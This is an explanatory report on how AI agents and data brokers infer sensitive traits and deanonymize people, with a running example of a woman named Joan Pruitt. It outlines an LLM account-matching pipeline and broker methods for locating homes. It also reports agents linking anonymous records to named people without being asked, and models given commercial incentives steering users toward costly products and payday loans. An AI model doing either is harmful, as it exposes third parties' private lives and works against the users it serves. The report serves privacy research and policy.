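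Friends and contacts also provide clues, because people tend to associate with others like themselves. If a person doesn't state their religion or politics but most of their friends do, an observer can use what the friends disclose to make a better guess. Kosinski and colleagues cite earlier work that predicted sexual orientation from a person's position in a Facebook friendship network, and the survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* lists several studies that inferred sensitive attributes from social links.

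Inference from data about similar strangers is the hardest kind to escape. Kosinski's model learned which likes went with being gay from volunteers whose profiles said whom they were interested in. Anyone could then apply the pattern to people who had left that field blank. The pattern would have been almost the same if one of the 58,466 volunteers had refused to take part. Refusing protects Pruitt only if a large share of the people who resemble her also refuse, and each of them may have a good reason to agree, such as a discount or a useful app. In Dickey's example, Alice shares data from a health tracker, a model concludes that her postcode has a raised cancer risk, and her neighbour Bob may face tougher insurance screening.

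Refusing to share data still helps, because it removes the most specific clues. A guess about Bob from his postcode is much vaguer than one from his own search history. Du and colleagues say that AutoProfiler is less effective on people who post little. But nobody has measured well how much a model can learn about someone who leaves almost no traces, because studies of inference nearly always choose people with plenty of text to analyze.

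### Why rare conditions are harder

Suppose that 1 per cent of people have some illness, and that a model flags 90 per cent of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90 per cent of those who don't (its specificity). Among 10,000 people, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 who are ill, but also flags 990 of the 9,900 who are not. Only 90 of the 1,080 flags, about 8 per cent, are correct.

In the Pittsburgh example, a flag raises the odds that a person is ill ninefold from 1 to 99, so only about 8 per cent of the people flagged are ill. At the same sensitivity, the model would have to clear more than 99 per cent of healthy people for most of its flags to be right. An advertiser might still accept 8 per cent, because someone the model flags is eight times as likely to be ill as a random person.

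The same arithmetic applies to Kosinski's 88 per cent figure. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, a balanced cut-off would correctly classify about 80 per cent of each group. In the study's data, 4.3 per cent of the men counted as gay, so only about 15 per cent of the men flagged as gay would be gay. A stricter cut-off that correctly classified 99 per cent of straight men would raise this to about 53 per cent, but would miss three quarters of the gay men.

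High average accuracy on common attributes is weak evidence of accuracy on rare ones. About half of all people are female, so a guess about sex starts near even odds and one decent clue can settle it. For an illness that 1 per cent of people have, a program that always answered "no" would be 99 per cent accurate and useless. The design of a test can also hide the problem. Wang and colleagues took two thirds of their profiles from people with moderate or serious psychological distress, so a guess of depression was much more likely to be right than it would be in the general population. Huang and colleagues measured how often a reader could detect a condition that was really in the notes. Their figures do not show how often a hotel clerk who suspected diabetes because a guest wanted a fridge would be right, since many guests want one for baby milk or leftovers.

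Several clues together can overcome a low base rate. Three independent clues that each multiply the odds by nine would raise a 1 per cent chance to 88 per cent, so aggregation threatens rare secrets much more than any single record does. But clues about illness are often not independent. Numb fingertips and a metallic taste both fit chemotherapy, but diabetes can also cause the numbness, and a common diabetes drug can cause the taste. Far more people have diabetes than are having chemotherapy, so an observer who considers only cancer will overestimate how strongly the two symptoms point to it.

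Wrong guesses can do as much damage as correct ones. Kosinski and colleagues mention an American retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them vouchers. They point out that such vouchers could lead an unmarried woman's family to learn of her pregnancy, or to wrongly suspect one, in a culture where pregnancy outside marriage is unacceptable. They warn that even incorrect predictions could threaten someone's "well-being, freedom, or even life".

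Asking a model for its reasons does not reliably catch its mistakes. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 508 everyday videos from 58 people. The models beat human evaluators on every attribute, but their explanations often did not match what had driven their answers. They sometimes cited objects, such as mobile phones, that had made their guesses worse. If an employer wrongly infers that Pruitt has cancer, she may never find out. If she does, the surest way to prove him wrong is to show him her medical records, which she has a right to keep private.

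## How AI agents link anonymous accounts to named people

An employer may read the gardening forum and conclude that "heronwater" is having chemotherapy, but he has learned nothing about Joan Pruitt unless he knows the account is hers. To find out, he has to search other sources for someone who fits the posts, and he may pick the wrong woman or find nobody. Researchers therefore report both precision and recall. Suppose an agent studies 100 accounts whose owners all appear somewhere on the web, names the owners of 40 and gets 36 right. Its precision is 90 per cent (36 of 40) and its recall is 36 per cent (36 of 100). An agent that answers only when it is very sure makes fewer mistakes but misses more people, so a searcher can usually raise precision by accepting lower recall, or the reverse.

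### What early models lacked

As recently as 2023, LLMs were bad at naming the people in anonymised court rulings. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) tested a range of models on 7,673 rulings by Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which removes the names of the people involved. The models correctly named one person. When GPT-4 was given the 50 most promising rulings, it kept answering that the person was not in the text. GPT-4 did have the general knowledge to identify people in other texts. When the researchers masked the names in Wikipedia biographies, it got at least part of the name right 71 per cent of the time, with five guesses allowed.

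The same model did much better when the researchers gave it text from news articles. They had already identified the people behind seven of the rulings by hand, using newspaper reports that each gave different details. They collected about 100 relevant articles per ruling, added 1,000 irrelevant ones, and used software to pick out the passages most similar to each ruling. Given those passages, GPT-4 named five of the seven people, though it gave the full name only once. Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk was minimal for now. But the models mainly lacked a way to find the articles, and an agent can search the web for them.

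### An agent with a search engine

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers knew who the users were because all of them had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. An LLM summarised each user's posts, removing the user's name, handles, personal websites and other direct identifiers but keeping cities, institutions, hobbies and the names of colleagues. The agent then searched the web to find the person described. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, so 90 per cent of the names it gave were correct. It gave no answer for nearly all the rest.

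Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6. That is still too much for the salesman who valued checking a random household at 50 cents. A stalker, or a company that wants to know which employee is complaining about it online, could easily afford it. Lermen and colleagues estimate that the agent did in minutes what could take a human investigator hours.

The agent's success depended heavily on what people wrote about. Among Reddit users on academic forums, it correctly named 13 of 25, and 72 per cent of the names it gave were correct. Among people who had asked for advice about software careers, it correctly named 9 of 36, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were correct. Many of the career posts were about generic software topics and never mentioned an employer or a project.

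The 67 per cent figure also comes from people who were not hiding their identities. Somebody who links to his LinkedIn page from his profile has no reason to avoid mentioning his university or his boss, and removing the link afterwards doesn't make his other posts more guarded. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. They made the ethical choice not to test the agent on Hacker News or Reddit users who really were anonymous, so they didn't measure the most interesting figure, its success rate on those users.

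### Interviews with the names removed

Researchers were able to test deanonymization on one set of real anonymized documents. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, including 125 with scientists, after removing direct identifiers. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works. This identified the interviewee in some cases, but finding the paper is not always enough because a paper usually has several authors.

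Lermen and colleagues had an AI agent try to identify 33 scientists from interviews about their past research. The agent named 11 people. The researchers judged that nine names were correct and two conflicted with the transcript, a precision of 82 per cent. Ko, Jeong and colleagues identified six scientists in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), but could not tell whether they were the same six that Li had identified. In one case, the interviewee had described a philosophy of research in nearly the same words as a public profile page.

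Nobody outside Anthropic can properly check these results, because the true names are not public. The researchers also picked the interviews that looked most promising, so the nine scientists make up 27 per cent of that selection but only 7 per cent of all 125.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) ran an agent on all 1,250 interviews, and it confidently named a person for 72 of them. They then repeated the search up to four times and kept a name only if it came up in at least three runs. This removed about two in five of the names and left 42. A different method added one more, bringing the total to 43, or 3.4 per cent of the interviews. The rate was higher among scientists, presumably because their publications describe the same work they described to the interviewer. Names that came up consistently could still be wrong, because an agent can make the same mistake in every run.

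Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews so that they could test AI on people whose identities they knew. The interviews were based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about themselves. An LLM played each person in an interview about AI at work, using facts from those pages but hinting at names instead of stating them. The five best AI set-ups correctly named 47 to 48 per cent of the people. Anyone can download and run two of the models used in these set-ups, so the companies that made those models cannot monitor every use.

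The agents' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. For the six strongest set-ups, 18 to 45 per cent of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of those the agents marked as high-confidence. A searcher who doesn't mind missing some people can therefore discard the doubtful answers without extra work.

Professors were the easiest to find, with an average recall of 51 per cent across all the set-ups, and actors were the hardest, at 6 per cent. A professor's university, subject and publications are indexed online and together point to one person, whereas an actor shares each film credit with a large cast. Everyone in the test had publicised themselves, so the results do not show how easy it is to find an average person.

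Newer models are much better at this. On 143 of the interviews, each of which at least one set-up had solved, GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, used web search to name 42 per cent of the people. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95 per cent.

### How much is memory

An agent may recognise someone from its training text instead of finding them. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models have trained on Hacker News and Reddit, though probably not on LinkedIn. They argue that memory cannot fully explain their results, because the results improved when the model reasoned for longer. This is fairly weak evidence, since longer reasoning could also help a model recall what it has memorised.

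Wen and Li tested the question directly by switching off web search, and three of the models still named 15 to 28 per cent of the people. Even with search on, two of the best models often searched for the right name before it had appeared in any result, to check a guess. These cases made up about half of the two models' successes.

Whether the agent used memorized training data or a search makes no difference to the person named, but it matters for guessing who is at risk. Models memorize details about people who are described on many web pages. Joan Pruitt is named on a county deed and perhaps in a local newspaper, so an agent would almost certainly have to search to find her.

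### Matching one list against another

Web search has a drawback for researchers, which is that nobody can see how much of the work the search engine did. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that works on two fixed collections of profiles and looks for the same person in both. It has four stages:

1. Extract: an LLM reads everything a person has posted and writes a short summary of what it reveals, such as city, occupation, family and hobbies.
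2. Search: software converts each summary into an embedding, which is a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then shortlists the candidates whose numbers are closest.
3. Reason: an LLM compares the shortlisted candidates with the person sought and picks one or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. Calibrate: each match gets a confidence score, and the searcher accepts only those above a cut-off.

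The approach resembles the Netflix method, which also scored every candidate and accepted the best one only if it scored clearly higher than the rest. The main difference is that an LLM now reads the posts and extracts the details, work that used to make ordinary posts impractical to match.

In the main test, the system started with 987 named LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The table gives recall at two levels of precision.

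| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With the reasoning stage | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Embeddings are good at finding people who resemble the target but often can't pick the target out from among them. Reasoning matters most when the searcher can tolerate almost no mistakes. The classical method did badly partly because the test doesn't suit it. Lermen and colleagues adapted it from the Netflix method to count shared employers, cities and programming languages, and comments about technology may mention few of these.

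The figure of 45.1 per cent is uncertain. It represents about 445 correct matches and only four wrong ones, so a few more mistakes would change it a lot. When Lermen and colleagues tested how the number of candidates affected the results, they measured recall at 99 per cent precision again with all 89,000 candidates and got 33.0 per cent.

A test on film fans gives a fairer comparison with the classical method. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted both in the main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated the two sets of posts as separate accounts. An LLM turned the posts into film titles, estimated ratings and dates, and both methods used this data. At 99 per cent precision, the new system matched 2.8 per cent of the users and the classical method matched none.

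Recall depended mostly on how much people had revealed. At 90 per cent precision, the system matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Overall recall was 8.5 per cent, because almost half of the users had mentioned only one film and just 241 had mentioned ten or more. For someone like Pruitt, each extra year of posts on a second forum would make a match more likely, even if no single post identified her.

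The last test split people's Reddit histories into an older and a newer part with a year between them. The system looked for 5,000 people among 10,000 candidates and, at 90 per cent precision, found 67.3 per cent of them, compared with 0.4 per cent for the classical method. Each of these users had written at least 100 comments in both periods. They also used one account throughout, whereas someone who opens a second account to discuss an illness will probably write about different things there.

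Real websites have far more than 10,000 users. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90 per cent precision fell from 68.3 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55.2 per cent with 89,000. The fitted line falls by about nine percentage points for every tenfold increase in candidates, and extending it gives 45 per cent with a million candidates and 27 per cent with 100 million. These estimates go far beyond the tested range, and recall could fall faster. The reasoning stage can choose only from the shortlist, which may leave out the target's own account once a site has enough strangers who resemble her more closely than that account does. Lermen and colleagues made a similar projection for the split Reddit histories, about 35 per cent with a million candidates, and warned that it was coarse.

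### When the person may not be there

In every test above that matched two lists, the person being sought was among the candidates, but a real searcher often can't be sure of that. Most people in Pittsburgh, for example, have never posted on a gardening forum, so a system that searches one for each of them will have many chances to pick a stranger's account by mistake.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

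Precision(π) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the share of searches for which a true match exists. TPR, the true positive rate, is the recall. FMR, the false match rate, is how often the system picks the wrong candidate when the right one is present. FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is how often it picks anyone when the right one is absent. The numerator counts correct matches and the denominator all matches.

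A hypothetical system with a recall of 45 per cent, a false match rate of 3 per cent and a false positive identification rate of 1 per cent would look excellent in a test where everyone has a match. The table shows what would happen in 100,000 searches.

| Share with a true match (π) | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45,000 | 3,000 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 4,500 | 1,200 | 79% |
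| 0.001 | 45 | 1,002 | 4% |

Recall is 45 per cent in every row, but precision falls sharply for the same reason that most people flagged for a rare illness are healthy. With π at 0.1, if a company checked its staff against an anonymous complaints board, about one in five of its accusations would be against the wrong person.

π depends on the direction of the search. Someone who asks which resident of Pittsburgh writes as "heronwater" can use a list of nearly all the residents, so the right person is probably on it, though the list is long. Someone who asks whether Joan Pruitt has a secret account on a particular forum will usually be looking for an account that doesn't exist. Prior suspicion raises π, so an ex-husband who knows that she gardens and used to post about it starts with much better odds than a company that checks every customer.

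Lermen and colleagues nevertheless report that their system would find at least 9 per cent of matchable people at 90 per cent precision if only one search in 10,000 had a true match. In a million such searches, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine. At 90 per cent precision, it could make only one wrong match alongside those nine, so its false positive identification rate would have to be about one in a million or lower.

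The experiment could not measure a false-match rate as low as one in a million, because it included only 5,000 people with no match. A single false match among them would be a rate of one in 5,000, or 200 times too high. The claim therefore rests on the system making no false matches in 5,000 tries. But a system with a true error rate of one in 1,700 would also make none about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, a million searches would produce about 600 wrong matches alongside the nine correct ones, and precision would be about 1.5 per cent.

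The zero also explains why the reported recall levels off near 9 per cent as matches become rarer. When the false positive identification rate is zero, π cancels out of the formula. The appendix derives the formula but adds no unmatched searches. It also reports that ranking people by their similarity scores barely separated those who had a match from those who did not. That is hard to reconcile with a near-zero error rate, at least for the version that relies on those scores. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate varies a lot when π is small, and they did not run this test on their strongest system. The claim could be true, but supporting it would take about three million unmatched searches with no false match.

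They also argue that selection bias affects their recall more than their errors, because a well-calibrated system should not make more wrong guesses about ordinary people than about the people in the test. Even if they are right, the precision measured in the test would not hold for ordinary people. In the invented example, where everyone has a true match, suppose recall falls from 45 to 5 per cent because people are more careful. The false match rate is still 3 per cent, but precision falls from 94 to 62.5 per cent, because there are fewer correct matches for the same number of errors.

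### Linking records without being asked

LLMs have a smaller advantage when the data is already in columns. Ko and colleagues gave agents the Netflix ratings of 1,000 subscribers and a few ratings from one of them, with some of the ratings changed by a star and the dates shifted by up to three weeks. With two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right record 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.0 per cent for the classical method. The classical method scored 60.2 per cent when its tolerance for dates matched the three-week shift, which seems the fairer comparison. Claude 4.5 scored 53.3 per cent, but its results varied widely between samples. With eight ratings, GPT-5, Claude and the classical method all scored between 97 and 99 per cent.

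The records had no names, so the agent only singled out a row, although Ko and colleagues describe this as reconstructing identities. The labour did change, since Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design their scoring rule for the Netflix data, while the agents got plain instructions to compare films, ratings and dates.

The same researchers tried an agent on search histories that AOL released in 2006. They chose 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and removed any in which people had searched for their own names. The agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Among 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, it identified one person, who belonged to a group of at most 12 possible users. The cases were hand-picked, so they show that the method can work on searches and chats but not how often it would.

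The InferLink experiment tested whether an agent would identify someone when the user had not asked it to. Each case had two invented tables of ten people each, one with identified records and one anonymous, and exactly one person appeared in both. In one example, the user asked only whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. When the user had not asked for an identification, Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous record to the right person in 77 per cent of cases, o4-mini in 40 per cent and GPT-5 in 13 per cent. When the user asked the agents to find the person who appeared in both tables, the figures rose to 92, 48 and 85 per cent.

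Real tables are larger and contain near-duplicates, so these rates would probably be lower in practice. But the experiment shows that people can lose their anonymity even when no one is trying to identify them. An analyst at Pruitt's supermarket could ask an ordinary question about spending and get an answer that names the woman who answered an anonymous survey.

### Writing style

The systems above mostly rely on what people say, although people who worry about anonymity often worry about their style, meaning their punctuation, sentence length and favourite words. However, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent that measures style and used it to identify who wrote news articles.

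The agent worked reasonably well when the searcher already had a suspect. It scored 0.827 on F1 (a measure combining precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) when given 500 earlier articles by one journalist and a test set in which half the articles were hers. Its score fell to 0.674 with ten earlier articles, and to 0.363 with ten suspects instead of one.

The agent mostly failed when it wasn't given a suspect. With a prepared database of authors and their articles, its first guess was right 7.8 per cent of the time, and its top three guesses included the true author 15.6 per cent of the time. Without the database, it identified nobody. The main obstacle was again finding candidates, since a web search for 20 possible authors included the right one in only 1.2 per cent of cases. The agent used GPT-4.1, so newer models may do better.

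News articles are a hard test because editors make them sound alike, and most newspapers would cut a phrase like "needs washed". Still, style looks more useful for confirming a suspicion than for starting a search. If Pruitt wanted to keep "heronwater" anonymous, not mentioning her daughter and the local train would probably help more than changing her punctuation.

### From a name to a file

Once a searcher has a name, an agent can find out much more about that person. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their system only the names and main affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. The system searched the web, read the pages and pictures it found, and used each new fact to choose its next search.

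With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system found about 96 facts per person in 21 minutes, for less than $3. With GPT-4o, it found 70 in about five minutes. Human experts found 15 in 18 minutes but made no mistakes, while about 7 per cent of the facts found with Gemini were wrong, or roughly seven per person. Models without web search got almost nothing right about these people, so the results did not come from what the models had memorised.

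Because computer scientists leave unusually rich public records, Chen and colleagues ran a second study with 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds. The system, now using GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed that 92 per cent were accurate. Three quarters of them discovered information that somebody had published without their consent. A large share of the people studied were still scholars, so the system would probably find less about someone with a smaller online presence.

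The system inferred some of the most sensitive facts, which were not written down anywhere. One participant's public hobby account had location tags from cafés near work on weekdays and from another city at weekends, along with regular posts about expensive restaurants. The system used these to work out the person's weekly travel routine, where the family home was and roughly how wealthy the person was. The participant was shocked and confirmed that all of it was correct.

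A searcher could use the two kinds of agent together, paying $1 to $4 for an attempt to name "heronwater" and up to $3 more for a file on the person named. The file would hold Pruitt's remarks about gloves and metal alongside her address and job. If the first agent picked the wrong woman, the second would add those remarks to a largely accurate file on a stranger, and the accurate details would make the mistake harder to notice.

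## What companies hold, infer and sell

The agents in these tests searched the open web, but companies hold records that aren't there, such as Joan Pruitt's loyalty account and her phone's location history. Much of the best evidence on how companies combine and sell such records comes from cases against data brokers brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection regulator. Its complaints contain allegations rather than proven facts, but they quote the companies' own emails and marketing.

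### From a phone to a front door

Suppose Pruitt opens a weather app in the waiting room of a cancer clinic, with location sharing switched on. To fill an advertising slot, code in the app sends a "bid request" to an advertising exchange. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, a complaint against a data broker, such a request contains the time, the name of the app, the make of the phone, its precise location and its mobile advertising ID. The request does not include Pruitt's name, but the phone's operating system assigns the advertising ID so that companies can track activity on the phone and target adverts to it.

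Advertisers then bid for the slot in a fraction of a second. Only one wins, but all of them can see and copy the request. Mobilewalla allegedly kept the data from auctions it lost, although the exchanges' terms forbade this. It estimated that about 60 per cent of its consumer data came from exchanges between January 2018 and June 2020, when it collected more than two billion advertising IDs. According to an FTC explainer, experts have warned that few if any technical controls stop bidders from keeping what they see.

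Next, the broker adds other records that carry the same ID. Mobilewalla bought phone numbers and hashed email addresses this way. Hashing turns an email address into a scrambled string, and companies that use the same method always get the same string from the same address. Two companies can therefore match their records of Pruitt without showing each other her email address.

Location alone is often enough to find a home. Kochava, a broker in Idaho, told potential customers that it looked at where a phone rested between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., excluded known business premises, and grouped phones that regularly shared a location into households. Anyone could then look up the owner of Pruitt's house in the county records. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that Kochava also sold a file linking advertising IDs to names, home addresses, emails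 and phone numbers, which would let customers skip the records search. The file linked several IDs to the same person, so resetting the ID on her phone might not have helped Pruitt.

Kochava's customers often paid tens of thousands of dollars a month, but until about June 2022 anyone could request a free sample containing a week of location data through Amazon's online marketplace. An applicant could use a personal email address, give the company name as "self" and the purpose as "business", and get approval in as little as 24 hours. One day of the sample covered 61.8 million devices. The FTC found a phone in the sample that had visited a women's reproductive health clinic and traced it to a single-family house.

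Brokers have reason to exaggerate, so their figures need some scepticism. Kochava advertised profiles of more than 300 million individuals in the United States, which is more than the number of adults there, so the total must include children, duplicates or the dead. It also sold a list of 11.4 million devices belonging to "expecting parents". Americans have about 3.6 million babies a year, so roughly 2.7 million women are pregnant at any time, which makes 5.4 million expecting parents if each has a partner. Kochava built the list from people's use of pregnancy, ovulation and menstruation apps, and many users of those apps are not pregnant. If the devices were all American, a large share of the list was probably wrong.

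### From a till to fifty companies

Unlike location records, which are linked to a name later, purchase records usually include the customer's name from the start, and companies then add other data. Customers of Kroger, one of the largest American grocery chains, use a loyalty card in more than 95 per cent of transactions, according to Consumer Reports' *Inside Kroger's Secret Shopper Profiles*. To get the card, they give their name, address, email and phone number. The journalist Jon Keegan said on WRVO (2023), a public radio station, that Kroger uses these details to obtain more data about them from brokers, including race and financial information.

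Kroger's in-house data unit analyses the combined file to choose discounts, and the company also sells data for marketing. Hazem Salem, a customer in Oregon, used a state law to obtain his 62-page profile. Kroger told him in writing that it might have shared the profile with more than 50 companies, including two tobacco companies, financial institutions and one of the country's largest data brokers. Kroger told Consumer Reports that the tobacco companies get only "limited point of sale data", and that two firms that run benefit cards get shopping data to check which products the cards cover. Kroger's privacy policy also allows it to infer facts about customers' health from their shopping where the law permits. An example of such an inference would be that a customer who buys ginger sweets and cotton caps is having chemotherapy.

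Most of Salem's profile was wrong. It described a woman in a household of two with a high-school education and an income of about $66,000. Salem is a man in a family of three who works as an electrical engineer and earns more than $100,000. One file is not enough to estimate an error rate, and Salem shopped at Kroger only occasionally, so the company had little data about him. But a buyer who saw only the profile could not easily have told that it was wrong.

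### Who holds what

Shops, apps and online platforms observe behaviour first-hand that their rivals can't see, so they often earn more by keeping the data and selling access to it. For example, an advertiser can pay a platform to show an advert to new mothers in Ohio without receiving a list of them. TechRepublic's *AI Shopping Traffic Raises Retail Customer Data Concerns* (2026) reports that brands want shoppers who arrive through AI assistants to buy on the brands' own sites, so that the brands keep the customer data.

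Brokers such as Mobilewalla have no dealings with the people in their files. They know less about any one activity than the company that recorded it, but they can combine data from the gym, the shop and the phone. They mostly sell in bulk to businesses.

People-search sites sell personal information to anyone, with each search covering one person. A customer types in a name and gets addresses, phone numbers, relatives and sometimes court records. Of the companies that hold personal data, these sites come closest to making a fact public in the ordinary sense, and they are the most useful to a stalker. Customers also use them to check tenants, job applicants and dates. In 2023 the FTC accused two of these sites, TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate, of telling users that people had criminal or arrest records when some had only traffic tickets. It also argued that the sites had to follow the accuracy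 rules for companies that sell screening reports. The two sites paid $5.8 million to settle.

AI companies hold records of users' conversations, in which people often state what a data broker would have to infer. Pruitt might tell a chatbot that she is having chemotherapy and ask how to get rid of the metallic taste. Advertising gives these companies a reason to use such remarks. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Lindsay Owens, Ph.D*, Owens (2026) told a Senate subcommittee about an experiment that followed OpenAI's announcement of adverts in ChatGPT. Researchers gave language models commercial incentives and found that the models steered users towards more expensive products and even payday loans. Owens runs the Groundwork Collaborative, a think tank that wants to ban individualised pricing. The experiment points to a risk from commercial incentives, but it is not evidence that any AI company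 sells its users' conversations.

### What AI adds

Most of the supply chain described so far doesn't need AI. Matching two records by advertising ID is a simple lookup, and Kochava's method for finding a home is simple enough to describe in one sentence. Companies were selling lists of people by type before there were computers. An FTC staff history describes mailing-list companies of the 1940s that rented out the names of dentists and left-handed golfers, and some that listed sick people for sellers of worthless cures. Newer lists can be just as crude. The FTC accused the broker InMarket of sorting people into groups such as "wealthy and not healthy". Mobilewalla reported on the race of people protesting the death of George Floyd, which it guessed partly from the places of worship where their phones had been.

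AI makes the biggest difference with records that lack a shared ID or aren't organised in columns. An LLM can read Pruitt's complaint emails to a supermarket, her product reviews and her chats with the shop's assistant, and add "probably in cancer treatment" to her file. It can also match a reviewer to a customer, as Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. An analyst can ask in a sentence for a list of recently widowed customers instead of devising rules to find them. Callie Schroeder of EPIC, an American privacy group, told *TIME* in November 2026 that sorting so much data used to take "lots of manpower and a lot of time", and that these limits hardly matter with AI.

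Image recognition extends this to people who type nothing. Owens describes grocers that installed cameras and screens in frozen-food aisles, with software that estimates each shopper's age, gender, income and race. Experiments show what LLMs could add to a broker's files, but much less is known about how far brokers have used them. The Mobilewalla and Kochava complaints mostly concern data from 2018 to 2023, before LLMs were in wide commercial use.

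### Prices for one shopper

Individualised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, uses personal data to set the price a particular customer sees. In January 2025 the FTC published initial findings based on documents from six companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, that advise on prices or provide pricing tools. The companies had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops. Their tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history, abandoned purchases and mouse movements. In one example, a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results.

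That example and all the others were hypothetical because the law protects the companies' trade secrets. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz notes in *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study* that FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. The findings show that the tools have buyers, but not how many people pay more because of them or how much more.

Many of the known cases involve groups rather than individuals. Owens cites a 2015 investigation that found The Princeton Review charging more for test preparation in postcodes with large Asian populations, and another that found Tinder charging more to users over 30. In a more recent case, a New York hotel room cost more than $800 a night for someone browsing from San Francisco and $318 for someone in Kansas City. In 2012, the travel site Orbitz changed which hotels people saw rather than the price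 of a given room, showing Mac users more expensive hotels because they tended to spend more.

The best-known recent case may not have involved personal data. In December 2025 Consumer Reports, Groundwork and the news outlet More Perfect Union revealed that the delivery company Instacart was letting grocers show different shoppers different prices for the same item, in the same shop, at the same time. A letter from Senate Democrats cites differences of up to 23 per cent. Common Dreams reports that the investigators did not find that Instacart was using postcodes or incomes to set the prices, though it could have done so. The shoppers were in a pricing experiment, which a company can use to learn who will tolerate a higher price.

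White reports in *US Senate Judiciary unpacks potential paths to address surveillance pricing* that some people defend individualised pricing because it can make products affordable to more "price-sensitive" customers. This can happen. For example, a shop might pay $4 for a tube of hand cream and have one customer who would pay up to $10 and another who would pay up to $6. With a single price, the shop earns most by charging $10, and the second customer goes without. If it charges each customer their limit, both get the cream and its profit rises from $6 to $8. But if the second customer would pay up to $8, the most profitable single price is $8, and both customers buy anyway. With individual prices, the first customer would then just pay $2 more. In both cases the shop keeps the whole gain from individual pricing, unless a nearby competitor sells the cream for less.

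The size of the gain to sellers is also uncertain. Owens says the companies in the FTC study claimed that their tools could raise revenue by 2 to 5 per cent and margins by 1 to 4 per cent. Those are sales claims, and it is unclear whether the margin figures are percentage points or relative increases. If a grocer keeps two cents of every dollar, raising its margin by one percentage point would increase its profit on the same sales by half, while raising it by 1 per cent would increase that profit by only 1 per cent. Owens also cites Walmart's report that customers who use its AI assistant spend about 35 per cent more than those who don't, but this may be because people with more to buy are more likely to use it.

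### Other uses, and theft

Some of the best-documented uses are unrelated to shopping. According to the FTC, Mobilewalla drew a virtual boundary around nurses' homes and certain healthcare centres so that a client could recruit the nurses for a competitor. It also tried to track where union organisers travelled. Another client proposed tracking where people involved in a private lawsuit had been over the previous two years, including whether they had visited federal law-enforcement offices. Mobilewalla also supplied data for government purposes.

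The FTC also describes a group that used phone location data to identify a Catholic priest who had visited places associated with gay people, and the priest had to resign. The group was tracking only priests, so it had fewer chances to pick the wrong person than if it had searched the whole population.

Thieves can also take data that a broker would never have sold them. In 2024 hackers leaked records that included names, addresses and social security numbers from National Public Data, a background-check company in Florida. The company filed for bankruptcy that October. A small company can hold files on much of the population without having the money to compensate people whose data leaks.

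### What encourages companies and what restrains them

Selling data can produce a large share of a company's profits even if each person's file is worth little. Consumer Reports cites an estimate that Kroger's marketing division made $527 million in 2024, or about $8 for each of its 63 million customers. The group of businesses that includes this division produces more than 35 per cent of Kroger's net income, because selling groceries earns little.

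Companies say customers benefit as well. Kroger says it uses the data to offer discounts that people want and does not personalise the underlying prices. The discounts are real, but a fair test would compare what customers pay now with what they would pay without the programme, and Kroger's statement does not include that comparison. In a 2026 poll by Groundwork and Data for Progress, 72 per cent of people said they would accept smaller average discounts rather than give up their data for pricing. Most Kroger customers still use the card, perhaps because they don't know where the data goes or don't want to lose the discounts.

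Fraud prevention is a stronger argument. If someone uses Pruitt's bank card in Ohio while her phone is in Pittsburgh, her bank has good reason to check. But it needs to know only whether the two locations match, and only for its own customers. Fraud prevention therefore justifies some use of location data, but not the sale of lists of churchgoers.

Competition keeps a shop from overcharging for long if its customers can easily go elsewhere, but it also pushes data brokers to know more than their rivals. Mobilewalla's chief executive boasted in a 2020 email that the company could identify home addresses more accurately than its competitors because it could store data cheaply for longer.

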